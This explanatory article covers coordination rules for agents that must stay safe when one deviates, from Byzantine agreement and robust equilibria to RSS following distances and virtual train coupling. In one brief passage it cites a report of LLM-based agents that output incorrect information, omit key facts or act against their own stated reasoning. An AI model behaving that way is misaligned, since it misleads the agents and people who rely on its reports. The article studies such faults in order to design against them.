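# Coordination and handoff rules for autonomous agents that stay safe when one agent deviates

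## What coordination rules do and what counts as a deviation

Coordination rules tell agents that share a space, a resource or a task how to act without getting in each other's way. Road traffic, air traffic control, hospital shift changes, databases and warehouses full of robots all depend on them. These rules can govern spacing, order, permission and the transfer of tasks. A spacing rule sets the minimum distance or time between two agents, as when a driver keeps two seconds behind the car in front. A sequencing rule sets the order in which agents use the same place or resource, as on most roundabouts, where traffic already circulating goes first. A permission authorises an agent to act. Examples include a takeoff clearance and a software lock, which lets only one program at a time change a file. A handoff transfers a task, or the responsibility for it, from one agent to another, as when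 the day shift takes over a night nurse's patients each morning.

Most real situations mix these. An aircraft waiting to take off has a place in a queue, needs a clearance, and must keep a set interval behind the aircraft ahead. The actual interval between the two is their separation, which can be smaller than the rule requires.

An agent is anything that takes in its surroundings and chooses its own next action, such as a cyclist, a pilot, a delivery robot or a program. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent built on a large language model as software that plans, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome and repeats, a loop they say self-driving cars and chess engines also run. Coordination becomes an issue once one agent's behaviour can depend on another's, even if the only link is a file that both edit. In many of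 the commercial handoffs they found in mid-2026, one agent simply routed a customer's query to a specialist agent with the whole original context, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools that start several worker agents in parallel were an exception.

*Robust Normative Systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, 2008) defines a set of coordination rules mathematically, as a list of forbidden steps drawn from all the steps that any agent could take from any state of the system. The rules are effective if the system does what its designer wanted once those steps are deleted. But deleting a step from a model does not stop a real agent from taking it. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes norms, which an agent can break, such as a stop sign, from constraints, which leave it no choice, such as a locked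 gate. Many coordination rules are closer to norms.

### Safety and liveness

Designers usually want two things from coordination rules. At a road junction, for example, cars should never collide, and every car should eventually get across. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced the terms safety and liveness for these two kinds of requirement, in work on programs whose parts run at the same time. Safety means that something will not happen, and liveness means that something must happen.

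Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) defines safety and liveness formally. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of system states, and a prefix is any opening stretch of it. A property is a safety property if a behaviour satisfies it exactly when every finite, nonempty prefix does. It is a liveness property if every finite stretch of behaviour can continue in some way that satisfies it. A breach of safety therefore happens at a definite moment, such as when the cars first touch. No finite amount of watching can establish a breach of liveness, because a car that has waited an hour may still get across. With a deadline added, the requirement "every car crosses within two minutes" is a safety property, because a breach shows up when the two minutes run out.

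Lamport argues that a property only an endless run can violate still matters, even though nobody lives forever. A program that never finishes will certainly not finish soon enough, and working out why a program must finish helps an engineer judge how long it will take. He also points out that a program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties, just as a junction closed to all traffic has no collisions. Any repair that makes a rule safer by making agents wait must therefore also ensure that the waiting ends.

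One of his examples is a two-process algorithm that he labels unacceptable. Only one process at a time may enter a certain section of code. Each process raises a flag to announce that it wants to enter, then waits until the other's flag is down. The algorithm is safe because the two can never be inside together. But if both raise their flags before either one looks, they deadlock and wait forever. Two polite people at a narrow door can get stuck the same way until one steps back. Stepping back is a fallback, the action an agent takes when it can no longer follow the expected sequence.

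### Deviations, as the other agents see them

A deviation is any act or omission by an agent that differs from what the coordination rule requires, regardless of cause or blame. Ågotnes and colleagues list accidents (a message fails, so some agents never learn the rule), deliberate breaches that serve the agent's own interest, and deliberate but irrational breaches (their example is a computer virus).

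Sometimes an agent is right to deviate. Slavkovik and colleagues describe a robot guide dog whose user tells it to go forward because the pedestrian light is green. The dog moves the other way because it has detected a car running the red light. A pilot who abandons an unsafe landing is also right to deviate from the sequence everyone else was counting on.

In the first few seconds, the cause of a deviation hardly matters to the next agent in line, which has to react to what it can see or hear. It therefore makes sense to classify deviations by what other agents can observe. Most of the fault classes from distributed computing, the study of computers that work together by exchanging messages, also apply here.

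| What the other agents see | Instance at a road junction | Nearest fault class |
|---|---|---|
| Late, or too early | A van arrives after its gap in the traffic has closed | Timing |
| Stopped midway | The van stalls halfway across | Crash |
| Aborted | The van pulls out, then brakes and backs up | None of its own: the expected result is missing and an unexpected action replaces it |
| Silent | The van turns without signalling | Omission |
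| Wrong action | The van drives through a red light | Commission, which falls under Byzantine |
| Contradictory or false messages | The van signals right and turns left | Byzantine |

*Adversary-Augmented Simulation for Fairness Evaluation and Defense in Hyperledger Fabric* (2025) describes nested classes of fault, in which a crash is an omission that lasts from some moment onwards, an omission is a message delayed forever, and a Byzantine fault can be any behaviour. A rule that withstands Byzantine faults therefore also withstands crashes, but a rule designed for crashes may not withstand a false message. Calling a rule "fault-tolerant" thus means little without a fault class and a threshold, usually the share of participants that may fail.

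*Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) classifies a service that comes too early or too late as a timing failure. It also distinguishes a halting crash, after which the system never restarts, from a pause crash, after which it restarts in the state it had just before the crash. A pause crash can be worse for the other agents, because the restarted agent resumes from its old state after conditions have changed.

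When an expected message does not arrive, an agent cannot easily tell why. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) gives three faults that could explain it: the sender did not send the message, the receiver did not take it in, or the link did not carry it. The message may also just be slow. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) notes that real networks have no upper bound on delivery time, so an agent that gives up after ten seconds is guessing that the message will not come. Lecture notes from UNSW in Sydney distinguish fail-stop servers, which halt in a way their clients can detect, from fail-silent servers, which halt without their clients knowing.

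People disagree about how far to plan for the failures in the bottom two rows of the table. Common ownership removes a motive for lying, but it does little to prevent unintended false messages. *The Computer System Trail* therefore seems too generous in saying that systems inside one organisation's network need to plan only for crashes because nobody there is malicious. Course slides from the University of Minnesota define a commission failure as a server doing something it should not have done, with no mention of motive. *AMECOS* (2024) lists implementation errors alongside attacks as sources of Byzantine behaviour, and *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) adds temporary malfunctions that corrupt a component's internal state. Reid and colleagues describe AI agents, all under one organisation's control, that output incorrect information, leave out key facts which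 the receiver then fills in wrongly, or act against their own stated reasoning.

The borrowed classes don't capture one effect of failure in moving agents, which is that an agent that stops answering can also physically block others. When a server crashes, others can often work around it unless it holds a lock, but a van that stalls in a junction also blocks traffic there.

The effect of a deviation depends on which agent deviates as well as how. In an example from Ågotnes and colleagues, four agents share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* the printer and a scanner, *c* a scanner and a PC, and *d* only a scanner. The rule is that an agent holding everything it needs must release it all at its next turn, and the aim is that every agent gets what it needs again and again. If either *a* or *b* keeps the printer, the other never gets it, so the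 rule works only if both comply. If *c* alone keeps a scanner, the other scanner still circulates, but if *c* and *d* each keep one, *b* waits forever. Ågotnes and colleagues also define k-robustness, which measures how many agents could deviate with the rules still effective, but in this example that number is less informative than knowing which agents deviate. All of these are failures of liveness, since no two agents ever hold the printer at the same time.

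### Two vehicles and a one-lane crossing

With moving vehicles, a deviation can cost safety as well. All the numbers in this example are invented. A one-lane bridge is 100 metres long. Vehicle A drives onto it at second 0 at 5 metres per second, so it is due to clear the far end at second 20. Vehicle B approaches that far end at the same speed, in fog, and can see 12 metres ahead. B takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared. From a speed of *v* metres per second it needs this many metres to stop:

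*d* = *v* + *v*² / 2.5

That gives 15 metres from 5 metres per second, and 6.6 metres from 3.

Now suppose that at second 18, A stalls 10 metres short of B's end of the bridge. We consider two versions of this failure. In the silent stall, A sends no message. In the false report, a faulty position sensor makes A announce at second 20 that it is clear of the bridge.

Under the **enter on schedule** rule, B drives onto the bridge at second 20, whatever A does or reports. In both the silent stall and the false report, B sees A from 12 metres away, needs 15 metres to stop, and hits A at about 2.7 metres per second. When A is punctual, the rule works and has no drawback.

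**Enter once A is confirmed clear.** B now waits for A's report. If B has no report by the time it is 15 metres from the bridge, it must start braking, so even when nothing goes wrong it enters at second 23 instead of 20. In the silent stall, no report comes and B stops at the entrance. This avoids the collision, but nobody can cross until someone tows A away or B turns round. In the false report, B accepts the message, drives on at full speed and hits A at 2.7 metres per second, the same speed as under the timetable.

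**Enter once A is confirmed clear, and only while B can still stop or leave.** B waits for the report and also slows to 3 metres per second, so that it can stop within the distance it can see. In the silent stall, B waits at the entrance, as before. In the false report, B drives on, sees A from 2 metres before the bridge, and stops 5.4 metres short of A. It then has to back out, which it can do only if no third vehicle has pulled up behind it. B takes 33 seconds to cross instead of 20 on every trip, even when A's report is true. At 4.3 metres per second, B would cross in 23 seconds but would only barely stop in time. The rule doesn't specify how much stopping margin to leave, so that has to be chosen separately.

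Even this last rule assumes that A is standing still. If A were rolling towards B at 5 metres per second when the false report went out, and B met it in the fog, B would need 3.4 seconds to stop. In that time A would cover 17 metres, which is more than the 12-metre gap.

A coordination rule can be judged by what it assumes about the other agent, who notices when that assumption is false, and whether there is still time and room to act. Somebody notices in all the versions of the example, but not always in time. The timetable assumes that A is punctual, and when A isn't, B sees it 3 metres too late. Waiting for a report assumes that the report is true. It works well when the report is missing, because B notices while it still has 15 metres of road. With the speed limit added, B can also survive a false report, provided that A has stopped and the road behind is free.

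## Why rules that suit each agent can fail together

On the one-lane bridge, waiting for a report kept B safe only as long as the report was true. Engineers who verify systems with several parts describe this kind of dependence with an assumption, which is what an agent relies on others to do, and a guarantee, which is what the agent promises as long as they do it. The usual notation ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ means that component *C* guarantees *G* as long as *A* holds. Assume-guarantee reasoning combines such statements, one per agent, into a proof about the whole system, so nobody has to check each agent against everything the others might do. This reasoning goes wrong most easily when two agents rely on each other.

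### Two inspectors, each the other's backup

Suppose two inspectors check the same machine parts before shipping. Each catches 95% of the defective parts they check (an invented figure), and their mistakes are independent. If both check every part, they both miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of the defective parts.

Now each inspector starts skipping parts because the other is there as a backup. If each skips half the parts at random, an inspector misses a defective part with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.525, and about 28% of the defective parts get past both. One inspector checking every part alone would let through 5%. The pair does better than that only if each inspector checks more than about 82% of the parts.

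Each inspector could defend this arrangement with a true statement. A can say, "If B looks at every part, then every part gets looked at," which is true even if A never looks at anything, and B can say the same about A. But a conditional statement is also true when its condition is false, so if both inspectors skip every part, both statements are still true even though no part gets looked at.

The simplest repair is to put the promises in order, so that A looks at every part no matter what B does, and B may then rely on A. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example that fits the inspectors if 0 stands for looking and 1 for skipping. Each of two agents chooses 0 or 1, and only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe. An agent that must be safe whatever the other does can only choose 0. If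 the team does best with (1, 0), which frees the first agent for other work, this requirement rules out the best safe outcome. Once the second agent commits to always choosing 0, the first can choose 1. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling used this kind of order in 2024, with each agent relying only on agents earlier in it.

### When circular promises hold

Promises that depend on each other can still support a proof if each promise about the next moment relies only on what the other agent has done so far. For example, two robots carrying a pane of glass might each promise to hold up their end for the next second if the other has held up its end until now. If both are holding at the start, both hold for the first second, and the same reasoning then applies to every later second. Someone has to establish separately that both are holding at the start, because two robots that had both let go would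 also be keeping their promises.

The same argument doesn't work for liveness. If two drivers at a junction each promise to go once the other has gone, both can keep their promise and wait forever.

Adalat and colleagues work with agents that learn by trial and error to earn a shared reward. Each agent has a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A contract consists of one promise per agent, and a program certifies all the promises together before learning starts. The program first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety requirement. It then goes through every state the system could be in and deletes those in which some agent has already broken its promise. It also deletes any state in which it cannot give each agent a list of permitted actions such that every combination of choices from those lists leads to a remaining state. It repeats this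 until there are no more states to delete. If the starting state remains, the program certifies the contract, and the agents can choose freely from their own lists.

In one of Adalat and colleagues' six test environments, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. Until the runner reaches the goal, it must always have a way back through the doors it has entered or passed. If the runner's permissions had to be safe even when a holder walks off, it could never enter a doorway. If both holders make certified promises to stay put, it can enter. In three of the six environments, they found that no set of independent permissions could meet the chosen safety requirement. In the largest instances, the program considered up to 12,001 candidate contracts and certified up to 390.

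The guarantee applies only while every agent picks from its own list at every step. If a holder steps off its plate, the door closes and the runner may be trapped. The paper's learning curves show reward because its safety claim rests on the proof. *VACS* (2026) builds shields for agents that reason in text, and it also builds each shield on the assumption that the other agents respect theirs. Certification prevents the mistake the inspectors made, but it doesn't protect the runner if a holder breaks down.

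### Equilibria with a faulty player

The inspectors had a reason to skip parts. If a second look takes more effort than it is worth, then "A looks, B skips" is a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own. This definition only requires that a player gain nothing by deviating, so there is no limit on how much a deviation can harm the others.

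Halpern (2008), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, illustrates this with a bargaining game. If everyone stays at the table, everyone gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. With two players the payoffs are:

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stays | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| A leaves | A gets 1, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both staying is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who leaves gets 1 instead of 2. But if B is a program that crashes and leaves, B loses 1 and A loses 2, even though A followed the equilibrium strategy.

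In 1975 Reinhard Selten proposed trembling-hand perfection, a test of equilibria in which every player might slip and take any available action with some small probability. An equilibrium passes if these probabilities can shrink to zero in some way that keeps each player's strategy a best reply to the others throughout. The test rejects some implausible equilibria. Suppose a machine pays two players 1 each if both press a button, and otherwise pays nothing. It is a Nash equilibrium for both players not to press, since pressing alone gains nothing. But if there is any chance that the other player will press by accident, pressing is better.

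The equilibrium in which both agents stay at the bargaining table passes Selten's test. If B leaves with probability *p*, A can expect 2(1 − *p*) from staying and 1 from leaving, so staying is better whenever *p* is below one half. Passing the test means that a strategy is worth choosing when mistakes are rare, but it doesn't protect a player when a mistake happens. A still gets 0 whenever B leaves. Halpern points out that larger groups are more fragile. If each of the others leaves independently with probability *p*, staying is better only if *p* is below about 7.4% in a group of ten, or about 0.7% in a group of a hundred.

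Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced a more direct criterion in 2006, which Halpern summarises. A set of strategies is *t*-immune if no player who sticks to it ends up worse off when up to *t* others deviate. They pair this with *k*-resilience, meaning that no coalition of up to *k* players can gain by deviating together. Staying at the table is *k*-resilient for every *k*, because leavers never gain, but it isn't even 1-immune. Everyone leaving is immune to any number of deviations, since a player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, but each player then gets only half of what they would if everyone stayed.

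A strategy profile is (*k*, *t*)-robust if it is both *k*-resilient and *t*-immune, and an ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. Every game with finitely many players and actions has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, but Halpern notes that a robust equilibrium need not exist for other values of *k* and *t*. A trusted mediator who collects everyone's information and tells each player what to do can sometimes make one possible. Without a mediator, the players have to get the same result by exchanging messages, and some of them may lie.

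### How many agents it takes to agree despite a liar

Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied this kind of agreement as a story about an army, which is where Byzantine faults get their name. A commander sends his lieutenants an order to attack or retreat, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. The lieutenants can also exchange messages. A solution must meet two conditions:

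- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

The messages are unsigned, so a lieutenant knows who sent him a message but cannot prove to anyone else what it contained. Under these conditions, withstanding *f* traitors takes at least 3*f* + 1 generals. For one traitor, three generals are too few:

1. A loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack, because the commander is loyal.
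2. Now the commander is the traitor. He tells Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this. Lieutenant 1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so he must attack again.
3. By the same reasoning with the roles reversed, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports.
4. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks and the other retreats, which violates the first condition.

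Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one and refer them to a rigorous proof from 1980. They extend the result to larger groups by simulation. If six generals could withstand two traitors, three generals could withstand one by each playing the parts of two of the six, since the traitor would control only two parts. But three generals cannot withstand one traitor, so six cannot withstand two.

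Four generals can still coordinate if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant passes on what he received to the other two, and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two correct copies each. If the commander sends conflicting orders, all three lieutenants end up with the same three values and so reach the same result. They default to "retreat" when there is no majority or an order never arrives.

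Asking for less precise agreement doesn't help. Lamport and colleagues show that 3*f* + 1 generals are still needed even if the loyal lieutenants only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

Signatures help if nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter his message unnoticed. In the three-general case, a treacherous commander who signs two conflicting orders is exposed when the lieutenants compare them. Both lieutenants then have the same two orders and use the same rule to choose between them, so they reach the same decision. A treacherous lieutenant cannot forge a loyal commander's signature on a "retreat" order. With signatures, the generals can reach agreement despite any number of traitors, although the problem is trivial unless at least two generals are loyal.

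Halpern reports similar thresholds for replacing the mediator in a (*k*, *t*)-robust strategy. More than 3*k* + 3*t* players can replace it without knowing each other's preferences. With cryptography and a shared system for verifying signatures, more than *k* + *t* players can replace it approximately.

A lieutenant also has to know when to stop waiting for a message. Suppose a message takes at most *μ* seconds to prepare and deliver, and two working clocks differ by at most *τ* seconds. If a message was due to start at time *T*, the receiver can treat it as missing after *T* + *μ* + *τ* on its own clock. With a delay of at most 2 seconds and clocks within half a second of each other, the receiver waits until 2.5 seconds after *T*. Lamport and colleagues state, without giving the proof, that synchronised clocks or something equivalent are necessary even if all traitors can do is fail to send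 messages. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement when even one agent might crash.

Agents can also agree on something false. If a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value, these algorithms can only ensure that every working processor uses that same value. Vehicle A's report that it had cleared the bridge would still have been false with a valid signature.

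### Choosing which deviations to cover

One objection to guarding against every deviation is that it takes too much time and too many messages, and is sometimes impossible. Lamport and colleagues largely agree about the time and messages. In the last round of their algorithm for unsigned messages, four generals with one traitor among them send 6 messages, seven with two traitors send 120, and ten with three send 3,024. With *f* traitors, any solution may also have to pass a message along *f* + 1 links before a lieutenant can act on it. They argue that the only way to reduce the time and messages required is to assume something about the type of failure, for instance that a computer may stop responding but will never respond incorrectly. They would not accept such an assumption where a system needs extremely high reliability.

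The objection is a good reason to cover fewer deviations, but a usable rule still needs a list of the deviations it withstands and a fallback for the rest. In the generals' case, the fallback is a default order: a lieutenant who hears nothing retreats, and everyone knows this in advance. For the runner and the door-holders, the designer would have to say whether the rule covers a holder leaving its plate. If it doesn't, the runner needs a fallback for when the door shuts behind it.

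Experiments with learning agents suggest that the list has to be fairly specific. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments on tasks involving robot hands, quadrotor swarms, traffic control and power grids. The experiments disturbed agents' observations, their actions or the environment. Disturbances to observations and actions were either weak and applied to the whole team, or stronger and applied to one agent. A team that coped with noise in everyone's actions could still fail when a single agent's observations were noisy. The best choice of algorithm also depended on the disturbance. One of the three tested held up better against disturbed actions, and the other two against disturbed observations.

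Agents can learn to cope with a faulty partner by training with one. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a "Switcher" to training, which learns when to make an agent malfunction and which agent to pick. The malfunctioning agent then acts randomly or as harmfully as possible, while its partners learn to respond. The Switcher receives a penalty for each malfunction, so it learns to trigger them when they do the most damage. In a game where vehicles cross junctions, it concentrated them at the intersections and at the points where vehicles enter or leave. The penalty matters because partners that face an adversary at every step become so cautious that their ordinary performance suffers.

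In tests with malfunctions, this training raised the total reward by 11.1% in the junction game, 21.4% in a pursuit game and 44.6% in a foraging game, compared with the same algorithm without it. In combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft, the gains ranged from 9.3% to 116.7%. These are averages over only three training runs, and a percentage gain in reward is hard to translate into safety. Mguni and colleagues also report that a smaller share of episodes in the junction game contained a collision, which is more relevant to safety. Their convergence proofs cover simpler learners than the neural networks they tested, so there is no guarantee of how a trained team will behave with a fault it wasn't trained on.

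Even a complete list of faults would miss some failures, because agents can fail together without any of them malfunctioning. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define a coordination failure as one in which every agent chooses what looks best by its own estimates, but the choices are incompatible. Their method looks for starting positions where the agents disagree about how much reward they can get. If one agent expects a total reward of at most 100 and its partner at most 20, at least one of them is wrong, since they share the reward. In most of the configurations they tried, choosing test cases this way exposed more failures than random or evolutionary search alone. However, they counted any reward below a threshold as a failure, and a low reward can also come from one agent playing badly.

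## How much space to leave for another agent's worst move

A car following another on a motorway has to allow for the one ahead braking hard, and the follower's designer must decide how much braking to assume. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the self-driving technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules turn the legal idea of reasonable care into formulas, including one for the minimum following distance.

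### The distance, term by term

Suppose the leader brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The follower takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still accelerating until it does. It then brakes to a stop, perhaps less sharply than the leader. The gap must be at least the distance the follower travels from the moment the leader brakes until it stops, minus the distance the leader travels while stopping.

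Let *v* be the follower's speed, *u* the leader's speed, *t* the response time and *a* the follower's maximum acceleration. Let *b* be the follower's minimum guaranteed braking and *B* the leader's maximum expected braking. In the example, both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), *t* is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s².

| Part of the distance | Formula | Metres |
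|---|---|---|
| Follower at its starting speed during the response time | *vt* | 15.00 |
| Extra distance from accelerating in that time | *at*² / 2 | 0.38 |
| Follower's braking distance, now from 31.5 m/s | (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* | 124.03 |
| Less the leader's braking distance | − *u*² / 2*B* | − 56.25 |
| Safe distance | | 83.16 |

If the sum is negative, the safe distance is zero.

This calculation compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough if the follower brakes more weakly than the leader, as it does here. Once their speeds are equal, the leader is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

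Under RSS, a situation becomes dangerous as soon as the gap falls below the safe distance. Once its response time has passed, the follower must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped while the situation remains dangerous. A collision cannot happen before the danger begins, and at that moment the follower still has just enough room to stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues apply this argument to each dangerous period to prove that the follower never hits the leader from behind.

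The proof is an assume-guarantee argument. The follower guarantees its response time and braking, and assumes that the leader will not reverse or brake harder than 8 m/s². *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes how a car can apply such a rule while driving. A complex controller drives as long as the gap is safe. When it isn't, a monitor switches to a simple controller that only performs the required response. The monitor switches back once the gap is safe by a clear margin.

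### What 56 metres buys

If the leader could stop instantly, the follower could not count on the leader's braking distance and would need a gap of 139 metres instead of 83. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,225 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 748 with the longer one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the longer gap because treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Even 83 metres is more than many drivers leave, since the two-second rule gives 60 metres at this speed.

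However, the follower now depends on knowing the limit of the leader's brakes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, point out that the follower can't be sure of that limit, because better tyres, upgraded brakes or a driver with a strong leg can all raise it. Most vehicles, they say, are not designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some on public roads probably can. If the leader in the example brakes at 1 g, it stops about 10 metres sooner than the follower allowed for, and in the worst case the follower hits it at 9 metres per second. If the leader hits a fallen tree and stops instantly, the follower hits it at 21 metres per second (76 km/h).

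### Trains that count on the brakes ahead

Railways have traditionally chosen the longer gap. A train must be able to stop before the last known position of the train in front, however fast that train is moving. Ji, Quaglietta and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial potential field approach for virtual coupling train control with complete braking curve supervision*, call this gap an absolute braking distance, meaning the following train's braking distance plus a margin. Older signalling enforces it with fixed sections of track, while moving-block signalling measures it from the rear of the train ahead, so the protected stretch moves with that train.

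Virtual coupling would replace the absolute braking distance between trains with a relative one, which is the difference between the two trains' braking distances plus a margin. The trains would exchange their speeds and braking commands by radio and run as a convoy. Only the followers would use the shorter distance. The first train would obey conventional signalling, as *A learning model predictive control for virtual coupling in railroads* (2025) explains, because it has no convoy train ahead of it.

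Trains could save much more space than road vehicles because steel wheels grip steel rails poorly. *Follow me ... discreetly*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes a radio system for virtual coupling that DLR engineers tested in the Netherlands in spring 2025. The system is meant for trains running 15 to 80 metres apart, even though their braking distances are often between several hundred metres and a kilometre.

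*Modelling and analysis of Virtual Coupling with dynamic safety margin* (Quaglietta, Spartalis and colleagues, 2022) simulated a convoy of four different trains on the line between London Waterloo and Surbiton. With moving-block signalling, the front of the first train was 2,515 metres ahead of the front of the last. Virtual coupling with a fixed 50-metre margin cut this to 1,044 metres, but the trains often ran closer together than was safe. With a margin that varied with speed, position errors, delays and the trains' braking rates, the distance was 1,671 metres, 34% less than with moving-block signalling. Keeping safe distances therefore removed more than two fifths of the reduction achieved with the fixed margin.

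Part of the varying margin covers an emergency stop by the leader. This part equals the follower's ordinary braking distance minus the leader's emergency braking distance, or about 188 metres for two of the study's intercity trains, both travelling at 30 metres per second. But if the leader hits an obstacle and stops dead, the follower needs 375 metres even with emergency braking. The other parts of the margin help, but they are meant to absorb errors and delays. Quaglietta and colleagues also describe a 2010 proposal to keep a full emergency braking distance free at all times, so that the follower could stop in time even if the leader stopped dead.

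Signal engineers worry about this case. In Rail UK's *Closer running*, Ian Mitchell, a member of an international committee of the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, says that a derailment or an obstacle could plausibly stop a train in less than its normal braking distance, and a second train might then run into the wreck. He counters that the fair comparison is with one train of twice the length, in which all the passengers would be in the derailment. He adds that very close trains might be safer than moderately close ones, because the second train would hit the first before their speeds differed much.

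Shortening the safe gap between two trains a little can be worse than shortening it a lot, provided that the trains can withstand the smaller impact. In an example with invented figures, both trains travel at 30 metres per second. The first derails and slows at 3 m/s², and the second starts braking at 1.2 m/s² one second later. The second train must be at least 255 metres behind to avoid a collision. From 150 metres behind, it hits the first with a speed difference of about 16 metres per second. From 100 metres, the difference is about 19, but from 20 metres it is only about 9.

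Mitchell is less hopeful about capacity. Points, the movable rails that direct trains onto one track or another, sometimes fail partway. Trains taking different routes at a junction therefore have to spread out to full braking distance beforehand, so that each can stop if the points fail. The simulated convoy spread out this way when its last two trains turned off. On busy metros, the time trains stand at platforms usually limits capacity, and running trains closer together doesn't shorten it. Quaglietta and colleagues found that the varying margin cut the average time between stopping trains by more than 30%, but they simulated those trains in pairs. Zhang, Liao and Ji, in *A Comprehensive Review of Virtually Coupled Train Systems*, judge the evidence for high-speed and heavy freight lines limited.

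### When a disturbance passes down the line

A gap that is safe for two vehicles can cause trouble in a longer line. If each driver or controller responds a little late and then brakes a little harder to make up for it, the braking grows from one vehicle to the next. Engineers call a line string stable if disturbances shrink as they pass back along it, and string unstable if some grow.

Suppose the first car brakes at 3 m/s² and each follower brakes 10% harder than the car ahead. The tenth follower brakes at 7.8 m/s², and the eleventh would need to brake at 8.6 m/s². That exceeds the 8 m/s² limit that the next car behind assumes in the RSS example, even though the first car braked well below it.

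Some cars on sale have had this problem. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (2019) reports car-following tests with a commercial adaptive cruise control system, which uses its own sensors to keep a set gap to the car ahead. The system was string unstable, according to a model fitted to the data. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (2019) simulated lines of such cars and tracked how the smallest gap and the size of the disturbance changed from car to car, up to the one whose system disengaged.

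Radio can help, because a follower that receives a braking message doesn't have to wait until it detects the gap shrinking. A platoon is a line of vehicles that use such messages to drive close together, so its members depend on the messages being true and on time. *Analyzing Attacks on Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC)* (2017) simulated a platoon in which an attacker jammed messages or replaced positions, speeds or accelerations with false values. The study recorded only the first collision in each run because the simulator could not reliably reproduce pile-ups.

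*Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (2024) describes experiments in which false data passed between the leader and the second vehicle. A detector measured the mismatch between expected and observed behaviour and, to avoid false alarms, raised the alarm only after the mismatch had stayed above a threshold for 0.5 seconds. It detected the attack within a few seconds, and the platoon then stopped using the compromised data and rearranged itself. The controller also had to prevent a collision before the alarm, which a separate experiment tested. If two cars with identical brakes travel at 30 metres per second and the second starts braking half a second late, it needs 15 metres more to stop. With a 10-metre gap, it would hit the leader even if the detector took only the minimum 0.5 seconds.

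Late data have a similar effect on trains. When Quaglietta and colleagues raised the radio delay between two trains from 1 to 3 seconds, their varying margin increased the time between the trains by 4 seconds. Aoun, Goverde and colleagues (2024) simulated late position reports in *Analysis of safe and effective next-generation rail signalling systems*. Moving-block signalling could tolerate delays of up to 3.9 seconds on high-speed and freight lines, whereas virtual coupling could tolerate no more than 1.5 seconds. Beyond these limits, ordinary braking is no longer enough to keep trains safely apart, though they won't necessarily crash. Aoun and colleagues conclude that virtual coupling would need much more reliable position reports to be as safe as moving-block signalling.

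### Objections to the formula

Koopman and colleagues found that the formula can give too short a distance when the follower brakes harder than the leader. If the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the follower at 8, the follower's stopping distance is so much shorter that the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the follower is still accelerating for half a second while the leader slows, and it needs about 2.4 metres to avoid a collision before they stop. The original proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the follower brakes more weakly, so Koopman and colleagues give a corrected formula that does. Weast, one of the three, worked at Intel, Mobileye's parent company, and they describe their work as part of a project to validate and improve RSS. According to Ji and colleagues, most control methods for virtual coupling also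 check only the final stopping points and can miss the same kind of collision.

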